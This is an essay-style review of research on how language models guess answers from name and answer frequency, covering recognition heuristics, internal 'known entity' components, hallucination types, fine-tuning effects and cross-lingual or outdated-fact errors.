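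People also answer faster when they choose the recognised object, and they choose it more often under time pressure. Gigerenzer and Goldstein infer that recognition is a default, which people can overrule if they have time to see that it doesn't fit the question. But the same results would appear if time pressure stopped people from recalling other facts about the city.

People seem to judge whether recognition suits the *kind* of question, but miss it when someone has picked unusual examples. Pohl selected mountains for which recognition was useless, and his participants still mostly followed it.

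### Known and unknown names inside a model

For a language model, the recognition step would require some internal difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few components from a list of many thousands. For each component, they calculated the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. They then picked the components that best separated the two groups across basketball players, films, cities and songs.

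In the smallest Gemma model, one component responded to LeBron James, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and even to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

These components affect what the model does. The researchers asked the chat version of the model 100 questions about unknown names, and it sometimes declined to answer. When they strengthened the "unknown" component, it declined almost every time. When they altered the model so it could not produce that component, it declined much less often. The components came from a version of the model trained only to predict text, so the model already separated known names from unknown ones before chat training taught it to decline. The effects were weaker in the larger models, and producing them required changes about twice the size of the model's normal activity at that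 point.

This supports the idea that models could have a counterpart to recognition, and not only to fluency, when names are rare. But the parallel with people is loose. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. A name that appeared often in training, but about which the model learned nothing, would therefore count as unknown. Goldstein and Gigerenzer would call such a name merely recognised, and their heuristic is most useful for names of this kind.

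People also differ from models in treating a familiar name as evidence about the city. In these experiments, familiarity instead affects whether the model answers at all.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default because a group of components that lead it to say it has too little information stays active unless something suppresses it. The name "Michael Jordan" activates "known entity" components, which suppress this default, and Claude answers "basketball". Claude declines to answer about "Michael Batkin" because that name doesn't activate them. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components, Claude said fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

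The mechanism can also fail without interference, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a landmark paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Asked the same about a less famous researcher, it said that it couldn't name one with confidence. The wrong answer was a sensible guess, since Karpathy works in the field the paper made famous, but Claude mistakenly presented it as fact. A familiar name is a cue to whether the model can answer, just as it is a cue to a city's size, and in Karpathy's case the model relied on that cue when it was misleading. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, so other processes may have contributed.

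### What models can say about a name

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested recognition on a much larger scale, with 36 models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model what it knew about 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other things, and invited it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. Another model judged the replies, and each name's score, called NameRank, is the share of models that recognised it.

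| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Invented people and things (except papers) | .02 or less |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | .12 |
| Working researchers | .40 |
| Named machine-learning methods | .92 |

NameRank measures recall rather than recognition. A reply counted only if it stated a specific, true fact that the model couldn't have guessed from the question. If a medallist's name had appeared a hundred times in a model's training data but the model couldn't state such a fact, it would score zero, although a person who had seen the name that often would say they recognised it. NameRank therefore probably underestimates recognition.

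How often a model could use recognition to choose between two names depends on the reference class. A model recognizes almost every well-known city, so recognition rarely helps it choose between two of them. But a model that knew 40% of a large set of researchers would recognize exactly one name in about 48% of random pairs (2 × .4 × .6). If models used recognition as people do, they could often use it to answer questions about moderately obscure people.

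Li and Shi also had models compare pairs of names and report which they recognised better. These reports tracked how well known the names were to models in general more closely than what the reporting model had been shown to recall. A model reporting on its own knowledge may therefore be making another frequency guess, inferring that it probably knows a name because the name is famous. The test is hard because models mostly know the same names. The entity accounted for 56% of the variation in the judge's verdicts and the model for only 9%, so the two explanations predict different reports only for names on which a model's knowledge differs from that of the others.

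### Recalling something and recalling the truth

When a model answers from memory, the evaluation step would have to detect whether what it recalls answers the question. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that a model's internal state mostly reflects whether it is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, the strong link between Barack Obama's name and Chicago gives the right answer to one question about his life, but the wrong answer when the question is where he was born.

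Researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 statements to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, meaning it depended on something the model had learned about the subject. Otherwise they called it *unassociated*. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

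The researchers then tested how well different signals separate errors from correct answers. The table gives the results for Llama. Each figure is the chance that the signal marks a randomly chosen error as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct answer, so .50 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state where the answer begins | .93 | .69 |
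| Attention to the subject's name | .92 | .58 |
| Internal state at the subject's name | .91 | .65 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | .87 | .48 |
| Probability of the answer | .86 | .49 |

Every signal caught unassociated errors well and associated errors badly. The model's own probability, the obvious thing to check, was useless for associated errors.

Associated errors are also most common on popular subjects, where a reader is least likely to suspect them. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular subjects, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. The associated share of all errors therefore rose from about 1% on the least popular subjects to 29% on the most popular.

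Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that associated errors resemble correct answers partly because they defined those errors by their dependence on the subject's name. Their other measurements, such as the strength of the model's internal response to the name, don't follow directly from that definition, and these were also much the same for associated errors and correct answers. The models were small and completed sentences without reasoning first, and the researchers didn't test detectors that ask a model how confident it is.

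The two kinds of error roughly match two kinds of frequency guess. A model that knows nothing about "Brenda Johnston" has little to use except the relation itself, so it naturally falls back on answer frequency and completes her birthplace as "Portland". A model that gives Obama's birthplace as "Chicago" is guessing from association frequency. On this evidence, a model's internal signals could flag many guesses from answer frequency but would miss many guesses from association.

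In earlier work consistent with this, Saynova and colleagues compared exact recall with answers based on surface cues, such as a Korean-sounding name. Exact recall relied on the model's middle layers at the position of the subject's name, while answers based on surface cues depended more on late layers at the end of the prompt. This suggests that the two processes produce different patterns of activity inside the model.

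Their study also shows why consistency is a poor test of knowledge: a stable cue gives a stable answer whether or not there is a fact to know. They collected cases in which the subject of a question was invented, yet the same answer ranked among the model's top three for at least five wordings of the question. Llama 2 7B produced such answers for 1,960 invented facts.

### What sets the default guess

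If a model has no information about a subject, something still has to determine its answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found part of the machinery in small early models. In Pythia, which has 410 million parameters, the less certain the model was about the next word, the closer its predictions came to the overall frequencies of words in its corpus. Some neurons, the small computing units of the network, help to control this. Such a neuron raises or lowers each word's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency, which changes the probabilities to

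*q*′(*w*) ∝ *q*(*w*) · *f*(*w*)^*c*

Here *f*(*w*) is the word's frequency in the corpus, and *c* depends on how active the neuron is. If *c* is positive, common words become more likely relative to rare ones. If *c* is −0.1 and one word is 100 times as common as another, the more common word's odds relative to the other fall by about 37%.

Among neurons that move predictions towards corpus frequencies, the one that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely made common words less likely. This brought predictions closer to the true frequencies because Pythia, on average, predicted common words more often than their frequency warranted. The result concerns single words, not facts, but it shows that a model can overshoot the frequencies it learned and also correct for this.

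A chat model's default depends on its later training too. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on example answers. Some of those examples require facts that the model never learned. It can't connect such questions with their answers, but it can still reduce its penalty by learning what the answers tend to look like. The best it can do is a single blind guess for all of them:

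*P*(guess) = the distribution *P* that minimises Σ *L*(*P*, *sᵢ*)

The sum covers only the unfamiliar examples, *sᵢ* is the target answer or scoring rule for each, and *L* is the penalty. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this guess whenever it was later given an unfamiliar question.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one version, the right answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were all B or C. On new questions, the less the model knew, the closer its answers came to an even spread over all four letters in the first version and to half B and half C in the second. The familiar questions had the same spread of answers in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

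A model's default answer to unfamiliar questions can also be "I don't know". A model trained to answer unfamiliar trivia questions this way did so more often as new questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" answers were assigned to random training questions, the model didn't use the answer selectively.

Rewards had a similar effect. Under one scoring rule, a right answer earned 2 points, while a wrong answer or an abstention lost 3. A blind guess among four options averages .25 × 2 − .75 × 3 = −1.75 points, which is better than abstaining, and the model learned to guess. When abstaining had no penalty, it learned to abstain. A chat model's answers to questions it has no information about may therefore reflect the frequencies in a few thousand fine-tuning examples more than those in its corpus.

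Later work supports the practical advice but questions the explanation. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a base model, Qwen 3 4B, on each factual claim in its fine-tuning examples, using five questions with two attempts at each. They removed the claims the model couldn't recall consistently and fine-tuned it on the rest. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the resulting model made claims that evidence supported 56% of the time, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. The published percentages imply that false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. True claims also fell, from 5,061 to 2,561, because the model declined to write about 252 of the 500 people, compared with 4 after ordinary fine-tuning.

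*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes such errors to forgetting, arguing that training on unknown facts damages the model's knowledge of facts it had already learned. It tests this by measuring accuracy on well-known facts that were not used in the fine-tuning. The two accounts are compatible, but they predict different errors. Learning to guess should produce errors about unfamiliar subjects, while forgetting should produce errors about subjects the model used to get right.

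### A biased sample or a biased process

According to the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, people can make biased judgements by processing information badly or by processing a biased sample well. Errors of the second kind persist if people don't ask how their sample came about. Fiedler calls this failure to ask *metacognitive myopia*, and describes people as accurate users of data who are "naïve and almost blind" to its history and validity.

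In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) apply the idea to language models. They regard models as excellent statistical learners whose biases come largely from what they have sampled. They think models lack *monitoring*, which would detect unreliable information, and *control*, which would correct for it.

The ice-hockey league, where the corpus shares are 50% for Canada, 30% for the United States and 20% for Sweden, shows how to correct for uneven coverage. Suppose journalists write three statements about each Canadian player for every one about each other player. Dividing each country's share by its relative coverage gives 16.7, 30 and 20, so 25% of players are Canadian, 45% American and 30% Swedish. A model that learned the corpus perfectly would answer "Canada", while one that also allowed for coverage would answer "United States". The first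 model learned and used its counts correctly, but it would need separate information about coverage to detect that they were misleading.

Neural networks have some capacity for monitoring and control, although Scholten and colleagues say they lack both altogether. The "unknown" components in Gemma carry information about what the model can recall, and they affect whether it answers. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that lower a model's confidence while hardly changing its preferred word, which limits the penalty for confident mistakes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes detect and name a concept that researchers inserted into their internal activity. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models relied more selectively on their own numerical estimates than smaller ones did.

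All of this is evidence that models monitor their own state to some extent, but Fiedler's complaint is about the history of the data. A model can detect that its recall of a fact is strong, or that its two figures are far apart, without correcting for journalists' preference for Canadians. So the evidence counts against the broad claim that models do no monitoring, but not against the narrower claim that they fail to account for the history of their data.

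The narrower claim still needs testing. Scholten and colleagues list five symptoms of myopia, but describe two of them as exploratory and not yet extensively validated. One of those two is decision rules based on frequency, the symptom closest to the subject here. Popularity still swayed models in the balanced questions about rivers and mountains, where it was useless, but that doesn't show myopia. The models had no way of knowing that someone had balanced the questions, just as Pohl's participants didn't know that he had chosen the mountains. A better test would copy the Swiss cities experiment by asking a model about the same pairs twice, once about population and once about distance from the centre. It would check whether the model stops favouring the better-known name when fame is no guide.

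The myopia theory doesn't explain some errors, because they come from how the model processes a question rather than from a biased sample of facts. For example, a biased sample of facts about rivers doesn't explain why the order of two names affects which river a model calls longer. Biased sampling also doesn't explain why a model picks a scientist whom its own answers rule out. Scholten and colleagues accept that myopia won't account for every bias. It fits frequency guesses best when the model has only the counts to go on.

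### What a guessing model owes its listener

A listener can use a guess well only if they know that it is one and what it rests on. Take a listener who knows that half the league is Canadian, and who has found the model right 90% of the time. They ask about an obscure player and the model says "Canada". If they treat this as independent evidence, and assume that wrong answers fall equally on the other two countries, they will now put the chance that the player is Canadian at

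(.5 × .9) / (.5 × .9 + .5 × .05) ≈ .95

But the model's answer came from the same fact the listener started with. It contains no information about this player, so the right figure is still 50%.

If a model says "I don't know this player, but about half the league is Canadian," the listener knows not to count the base rate twice. A listener who knows more, such as that the team recruits mainly in Sweden, can also correct the guess. Since a model rarely knows how much harm a wrong answer would do, stating the odds lets listeners decide for themselves whether the guess is reliable enough to act on. Declining to answer would also be honest, but it would withhold the base rate from a listener who didn't know it.

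Models can say they don't know when training or the prompt encourages it. The question in NameRank allowed "unknown" as an answer, and models usually gave it for olympiad medallists instead of inventing a biography. The developer's chat version of Qwen 3 4B declined to write about 243 of the 500 people in the biography test, nearly as many as the model that Becker and colleagues trained for caution. Telling the leading models of late 2025 that wrong answers would be penalized worked less well, and they still answered too often.

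These tests mostly treat answering and declining as the only options. The main score in the biography test, for instance, counts a refusal as fully accurate, so a model that declined every request would get full marks. A reply such as "probably Canada" gets no extra credit for the "probably". The results therefore show much more about whether models can decline to answer than about whether they can label a guess and give its odds.

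Training a model to decline also works much better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still declined only 33% of new questions of that kind. If a model's internal state is much the same for a false association as for a true one, the model has little basis for declining one and answering the other. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking such answers against an outside source. For Obama's birthplace, that means looking it up even though the model's answer expresses no uncertainty.

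## Which factual errors the human criteria predict

It is often impossible to tell from a model's confidence that its answer rests on a familiar but misleading association, so it would help to know in advance which questions produce such answers. Research on people suggests that recognition and ease of recall are good guides when news and conversation cover things in proportion to whatever people are judging, and when the questions are a fair sample. If models guess from frequency, they should make errors where those conditions fail, and it should be possible to predict the wrong answer from how a condition fails. Seven predictions follow, and researchers have tested some much more directly than others.

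### Errors lean towards the more frequent candidate

The model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois from options that included the right answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici. If models guess from frequency, most of their errors should likewise be wrong answers that are more famous than the right one.

Abdallah and colleagues tested this with several versions of each multiple-choice question, which differ only in their wrong options. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers per question, and the researchers chose among them by Wikipedia page views. All three wrong options are more popular than the right answer in the "popular trap" version and less popular in the reverse version.

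Some of the most striking results are weak evidence of a preference for fame. In the trap version, every wrong option was more popular than the right answer, so even a model choosing at random would make all its errors toward more popular names. The 99.8% rate of such errors, on questions that models had answered correctly without options, is therefore unsurprising. The study also reports how often models chose from the more popular half of the options. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the trap version, this rate was 50.5% and accuracy was 58.7%. Because the right answer was always the least popular option, the two figures shouldn't add up to more than 100%, so the measure can't be working as described.

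Accuracy is more informative, because it should be lower in the trap version than in the reverse version if the model tends to choose popular names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to one set of 874 questions, on which random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Wrong options picked at random | Wrong options all more popular | Wrong options all less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
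| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1 | 58.7 | 67.3 |

Popularity made almost no difference to the accuracy of the four small models, but it lowered that of the two larger ones by about nine points. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. That could hide a preference for famous names in the small models, but it doesn't explain why the larger models lost accuracy, since stronger models should be better at ruling names out.

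The clearest evidence comes from a version in which every name is wrong and the right choice is "None of the above". One name is the most popular candidate and the other two are the least popular. Averaged across models, the popular name got 34% of the choices, "None of the above" got 11%, and the two least popular names got the remaining 55%, or 27.5% each on average. Knowing the right answer can't explain a preference for one wrong name over another, so the errors do seem to favour the popular name, but only slightly.

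### Errors multiply where mentions stop tracking the quantity

Newspaper coverage of cities follows their populations fairly closely, so a familiar name is a useful clue to size. Where frequency is only weakly linked to size, a model that relies on it should make more errors. For example, English text very probably mentions Ireland far more often than Burundi, but Burundi has more than twice as many people.

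Suppose a model goes by frequency in a share *r* of questions and gets a share *e* of the others wrong. If the more frequent item is the right answer in a share *v* of pairs, then

error rate = *r*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *r*)*e*

In the comparisons by Lehmann and colleagues, the better-known country had more people in 68% of pairs. If *r* = .2 and *e* = .1, this gives an error rate of 14.4%. The better-known chemical element had the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, which gives an error rate of 23.2% for the same *r* and *e*.

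The formula also gives a rough estimate of *r* from the results of Abdallah and colleagues. Popularity always favoured the right answer in their reverse version (*v* = 1) and a wrong one in their trap version (*v* = 0), so the difference between the two error rates equals *r*. It is about .09 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This fits the modest effect of popularity that Lehmann and colleagues found when they compared rivers, mountains and cities.

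Nobody appears to have tested the full prediction by comparing error rates across many quantities with different values of *v*. Such a test is difficult because *e* also varies. Models recall atomic numbers well, so they may make few errors about elements even though fame is misleading. A researcher could compare the same pairs of countries on several quantities, which would keep the names and their frequencies fixed, and ask for each figure separately to estimate how well the model recalls it.

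### Answers change with the language of the question

Bydgoszcz, in Poland, has more inhabitants than Brighton. Brighton is probably mentioned more often in English text, and Bydgoszcz in Polish text. A model that judged the cities' populations by how often each is mentioned would therefore get the comparison wrong in English and right in Polish.

Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes. The estimates were 34% lower in the attacker's language, with a margin of 11 points. The model was also more likely in that language to deny that the strike had happened, or to describe an attack by the other side. The total amount of text in each language doesn't explain the pattern, because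 the attacker's language has far more speakers than the other language in the Turkish case but far fewer in the Israeli case.

Steinert and Kazenwadel also checked Arabic news reports from the days after each strike. The model's figures were higher than the reported ones in both languages. The researchers suggest that the model failed to connect a strike with its own death toll and instead gave the toll of a better-known attack or a running total for the conflict. Since deadlier attacks get more coverage, such substitutions would push the estimates up. A simpler check of GPT-4 showed the same trends, but both models are now old.

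Newer models still give different answers in different languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) repeatedly sampled open-ended answers from four models, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and found the answers systematically unstable across languages. A frequency account predicts this instability, but so do other accounts.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes a more direct experiment. The researchers removed every mention of certain subjects from a model's Persian training text, then tested whether it could still recall facts about them in Persian. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English text, accuracy was close to the lowest possible level. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it was 46% to 51%. Leaving the Persian text intact added 24 points. The model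 therefore answers Persian questions partly from what it learned in English text, so its answers should differ less between languages than the coverage does. The experiment measured how often the model was right but not which wrong answers it gave.

The main rival explanation is that models fail to recognise a name when it is written in another language's form. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) reports that keeping names in their original form while translating the rest of the question removed 60% to 70% of the accuracy loss in Gemini 2.0 models. It also gives a counterexample to a simple frequency account, in which a question about Pavagadh, a place mentioned only in Hindi, got a correct answer in almost every language. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) finds that models rarely recall a fact consistently in two languages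 if they fail to match the two forms of the name.

These explanations make different predictions about the wrong answers. If the form of the name causes the error, restoring the original form should fix it, whatever the model answered before. If the model is guessing from frequency, its wrong answer in each language should be the most common candidate in that language's text. Checking this requires separate counts for each language, which are hard to get when languages share an alphabet. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* counts documents that contain both the subject and the answer, but "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French. No published study seems to compare wrong answers with separate counts for each language.

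### Old answers outlast new facts

Suppose a prime minister leaves office after ten years, and a model's training text ends two years later. If each year adds 1,000 statements naming the current prime minister, the text contains 10,000 that name the old one and 2,000 that name the new one. A model that reproduced these proportions would name the old prime minister 83% of the time.

Many answers are outdated simply because the fact changed after the training text ended. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used dated records to separate these answers from those that were already outdated at the cutoff. Llama 2, for which they use a cutoff of September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so frequency isn't needed to explain the error. The model also named Toshiba as the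 owner of the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, when the owner was Sharp. Sharp's ownership began before the cutoff, so older text naming Toshiba could have outweighed newer text naming Sharp.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, asked whether models lack the newer fact in such cases or only give it a lower probability. They collected 8,746 changes of office-holder, such as heads of state, chief executives and coaches, and compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new names. When the question had no date, the models gave the old name the higher probability in 53% to 54% of cases.

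The researchers then kept only the cases in which a dated question ("As of 2024, who was…") made the new name reasonably probable. In 4% to 10% of these, depending on the model, the old name was more probable without a date but less probable with one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt led the model to give the new name in 61% to 81% of those reversals. That rate is partly due to selection, because the researchers had used a dated question to identify the reversals. Even so, the new fact was clearly available to the model.

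This evidence counts against missing knowledge as the explanation, at least for the selected cases, but it doesn't establish that frequency caused the preference. Hossain and colleagues tested that idea only indirectly. In the three larger models, reversals were most common for changes that happened in 2020 and 2021. This fits a frequency account in which the new name had been around long enough for the models to learn it, but not long enough to appear as often as the old one.

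Medical questions give mixed results. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed their verdict. Eight models had to say whether each claim was supported, refuted or still uncertain. They gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of cases, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three verdicts.

Vladika and colleagues also scored the models against the old and the new verdicts using F1, which combines how many of a model's verdicts are right with how many of the right ones it finds. Six models matched the old verdicts better, by at most 4.8 points. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the new ones better, with OLMo 2 scoring 33.2 against 29.3. OLMo 2 matters most here because it is the only model whose training text the researchers could search. They found that the text mentioned older reviews more often,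 yet the model's verdicts matched the newer conclusions better. The balance of verdicts may have affected these scores. Of the new verdicts, 221 were "supported", compared with 152 of the old ones, so a model that tends to answer "supported" would look more up to date than it is.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports a stronger result in the opposite direction. Models asked what medical guidelines had recommended in an earlier year were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current guidelines, so old information doesn't always persist. Current guidelines may appear in more text than the versions they replaced, and frequency would then favour them. Checking this would require counting both versions in a training corpus.

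### Trick questions and chance

Frequency, otherwise a useful cue, becomes harmful when questions are chosen because the obvious answer is wrong. Suppose each question has *m* options, and a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks the most frequent option for the rest. If that option is always wrong, the model scores *k*. Random guessing scores 1/*m*, so the model does worse than chance only if *k* < 1/*m*. With four options, it would have to know fewer than a quarter of the answers.

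On everyday questions, the same model scores

*k* + (1 − *k*)*v*

where *v* is now the share of the unknown questions on which the most frequent option is right. The table compares two invented models, assuming that each knows the same share of trick questions as of everyday ones.

| Share known | Trick questions | Everyday questions, *v* = .7 | Everyday questions, *v* = .4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 76% | 52% |
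| 60% | 60% | 88% | 76% |

A 40-point gap on the trick questions shrinks to 12 points where frequency is a good guide. A model that scores 20% on the trick questions could be as accurate in one field as a model that scores 60% is in another. To estimate everyday accuracy from these scores, we therefore need to know how often the obvious answer is right and how often people ask each kind of question.

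The best-known question set of this type is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model of the time was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues point out that this trend is expected if models learn false answers from their training text.

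The result showed that models repeated popular falsehoods and that making them larger didn't fix this. It didn't show that 42% of their everyday answers were false, or how common each misconception was in the corpus. The 58% can't be compared with chance, because the models wrote their own answers. The result is now mainly of historical value for this subject, but similar question sets remain useful for checking whether a model can reject a tempting answer. A model that scores well on one must have some way of overriding frequency.

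More recent multiple-choice results mostly contradict the prediction. In the popular-trap questions from Abdallah and colleagues, the right answer was always the least popular of four options, but the models in the table above scored 31% to 59%, above the 25% expected from chance. Some models fell far below chance when the right answer was "None of the above". Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.2% on that version, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 68.6%, so the result seems to depend more on how readily a model picks that phrase than on how famous the names are.

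### Judgements reverse where rarity attracts coverage

Heart disease kills nearly 2,000 Americans a day, so another death from it isn't news. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared how many deaths 15 causes were responsible for in the United States with how much coverage they got in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the year studied, the ratio was over 18,000.

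The three outlets differ in their politics but covered much the same causes, so mixing sources would not remove the distortion. A model that estimated death rates from this coverage would rank homicide above stroke as a cause of death among Americans. People make errors of this kind when they judge causes of death, but there appears to be no direct test of whether language models do too.

A model might well avoid this error, because its corpus also contains many medical articles stating that heart disease is the leading cause of death. The prediction is more likely to hold for comparisons that few people have written down, such as between two uncommon diseases, one of which gets far more news coverage. As with rivers and mountains, asking the model for each number separately would show whether it had the information.

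The nearest recent test is *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025), which compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with an index based on expert assessments. The models rated most countries as less free than the index did, from 71% of countries for DeepSeek to 97% for ChatGPT. They underrated the freest countries most. Loaiza and colleagues suggest that this may be because journalists in free countries can report violations of press freedom, while censorship elsewhere keeps such reports out of the corpus. They did not test this explanation.

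Part of the pattern doesn't need it. In their pooled estimate, the gap between a model's rating and the index changes by −.251 points for each point on the index. If the gap is rating minus index, then

rating = constant + (1 − .251) × index

A country that scores 40 points more than another on the index gets a rating about 30 points higher. This is the regression towards the mean that any imprecise judge shows, and it doesn't change the order of the countries. Regression doesn't explain why the models rated nearly all countries too low. Critical coverage might, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the ratings of the United States. ChatGPT and Gemini both rated it higher than their general pattern would predict, although American journalists write a great deal about the failings of their press.

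Older research shows that the distortion in text is real but that models can partly overcome it. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that people write about unusual events at length and leave ordinary ones unstated, while impossible events hardly appear in text at all. Models therefore find it harder to tell likely events from unlikely ones than possible events from impossible ones. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models on the typical colours of objects, which writers seldom mention. Smaller models had exaggerated the bias in text, but very large ones, such as PaLM and GPT-3, overcame some of it. Those results are four years old, so there is little reason to expect today's models to simply reproduce how often text mentions something.

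### Obscure names draw stock answers

If a model has only answer frequency to go on, it should give stock answers about obscure entities when a few answers dominate, such as when the answer is a country. It should not do this when no answer is common, such as when the question asks for a person's father or a company's chief executive.

In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models about invented people and things, with 200 questions for each of 15 relations. One model placed "Tedoso Hall" in the United States and the star "Bolo-03459" in Scorpius. When asked for the chief executive of "Dalete Systems", a model invented the name Golan Vekstein. *PhantomBench* (2026) finds that models treat non-existent concepts much as they treat rare ones, which supports using invented things as stand-ins for obscure ones.

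Lu and colleagues wanted to know why models make up answers for some relations and decline to answer for others. A model represents each name internally as a long list of numbers. For each relation, they looked for a single rule that turns the representation **s** of a subject into the representation **o** of its answer:

**o** ≈ *W***s** + **b**

The rule uses the same *W* and **b** for every subject. The better it worked on real subjects, the more often the model made up an answer for invented ones, with correlations of .58 to .84 across the 15 relations. The rule worked well for the countries of landmarks and poorly for chief executives.

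A rule of this kind could produce stock answers. Because of how the researchers fitted it, a subject with an exactly average representation gets the average of the answers' representations. If the model's representation of an invented name is roughly average, the rule will give a result near that average, which common values influence most. This is an inference from the mathematics. Lu and colleagues did not check whether the models use such a rule or whether their wrong answers were the most common values in any corpus.

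The study tested whether concentrated answers could explain its result, since relations with a few dominant answers might both be easier to fit and invite more guesses. The link with the study's rule remained significant under five of six ways of controlling for this. It was no longer significant after controlling for the effective number of possible answers, so the two explanations overlap and the study doesn't fully separate them.

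The researchers had told the models to answer with a short phrase. When they instead told the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, most of them almost never made up answers. The prediction therefore applies only when a model gives an answer. Zucchet and colleagues found some contrary evidence even then. Their small models stopped following the overall frequencies for unknown people once they had begun to learn about individuals.

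It would be easy to test this directly on a model with open training text. A researcher could ask the model which countries invented landmarks are in, count its answers, and compare those counts with how often each country completes the same sentence in the corpus. If the model only used surface cues, it would answer with Slavic countries for Slavic-sounding names, and give the overall favourite mainly when a name offered no hint.

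### One fact in two directions

Frequency can affect whether a model accepts different statements of the same fact. OLMo2-13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but didn't agree that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four relations that must hold both ways: being married, being siblings, being twin towns and sharing a border. The researchers counted how often each name appears in Dolma, the open corpus that they treat as the OLMo models' training text. They then asked the models whether each fact was true, with the entities named in each order. They tried up to 36 combinations of aliases per fact and counted the fact as recognised if the model accepted any of them.

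The table gives the share of marriages that OLMo2-32B recognised when one spouse had more than 100,000 mentions.

| Mentions of the other spouse | Famous spouse first | Less famous spouse first |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.9% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2% | 66.2% |

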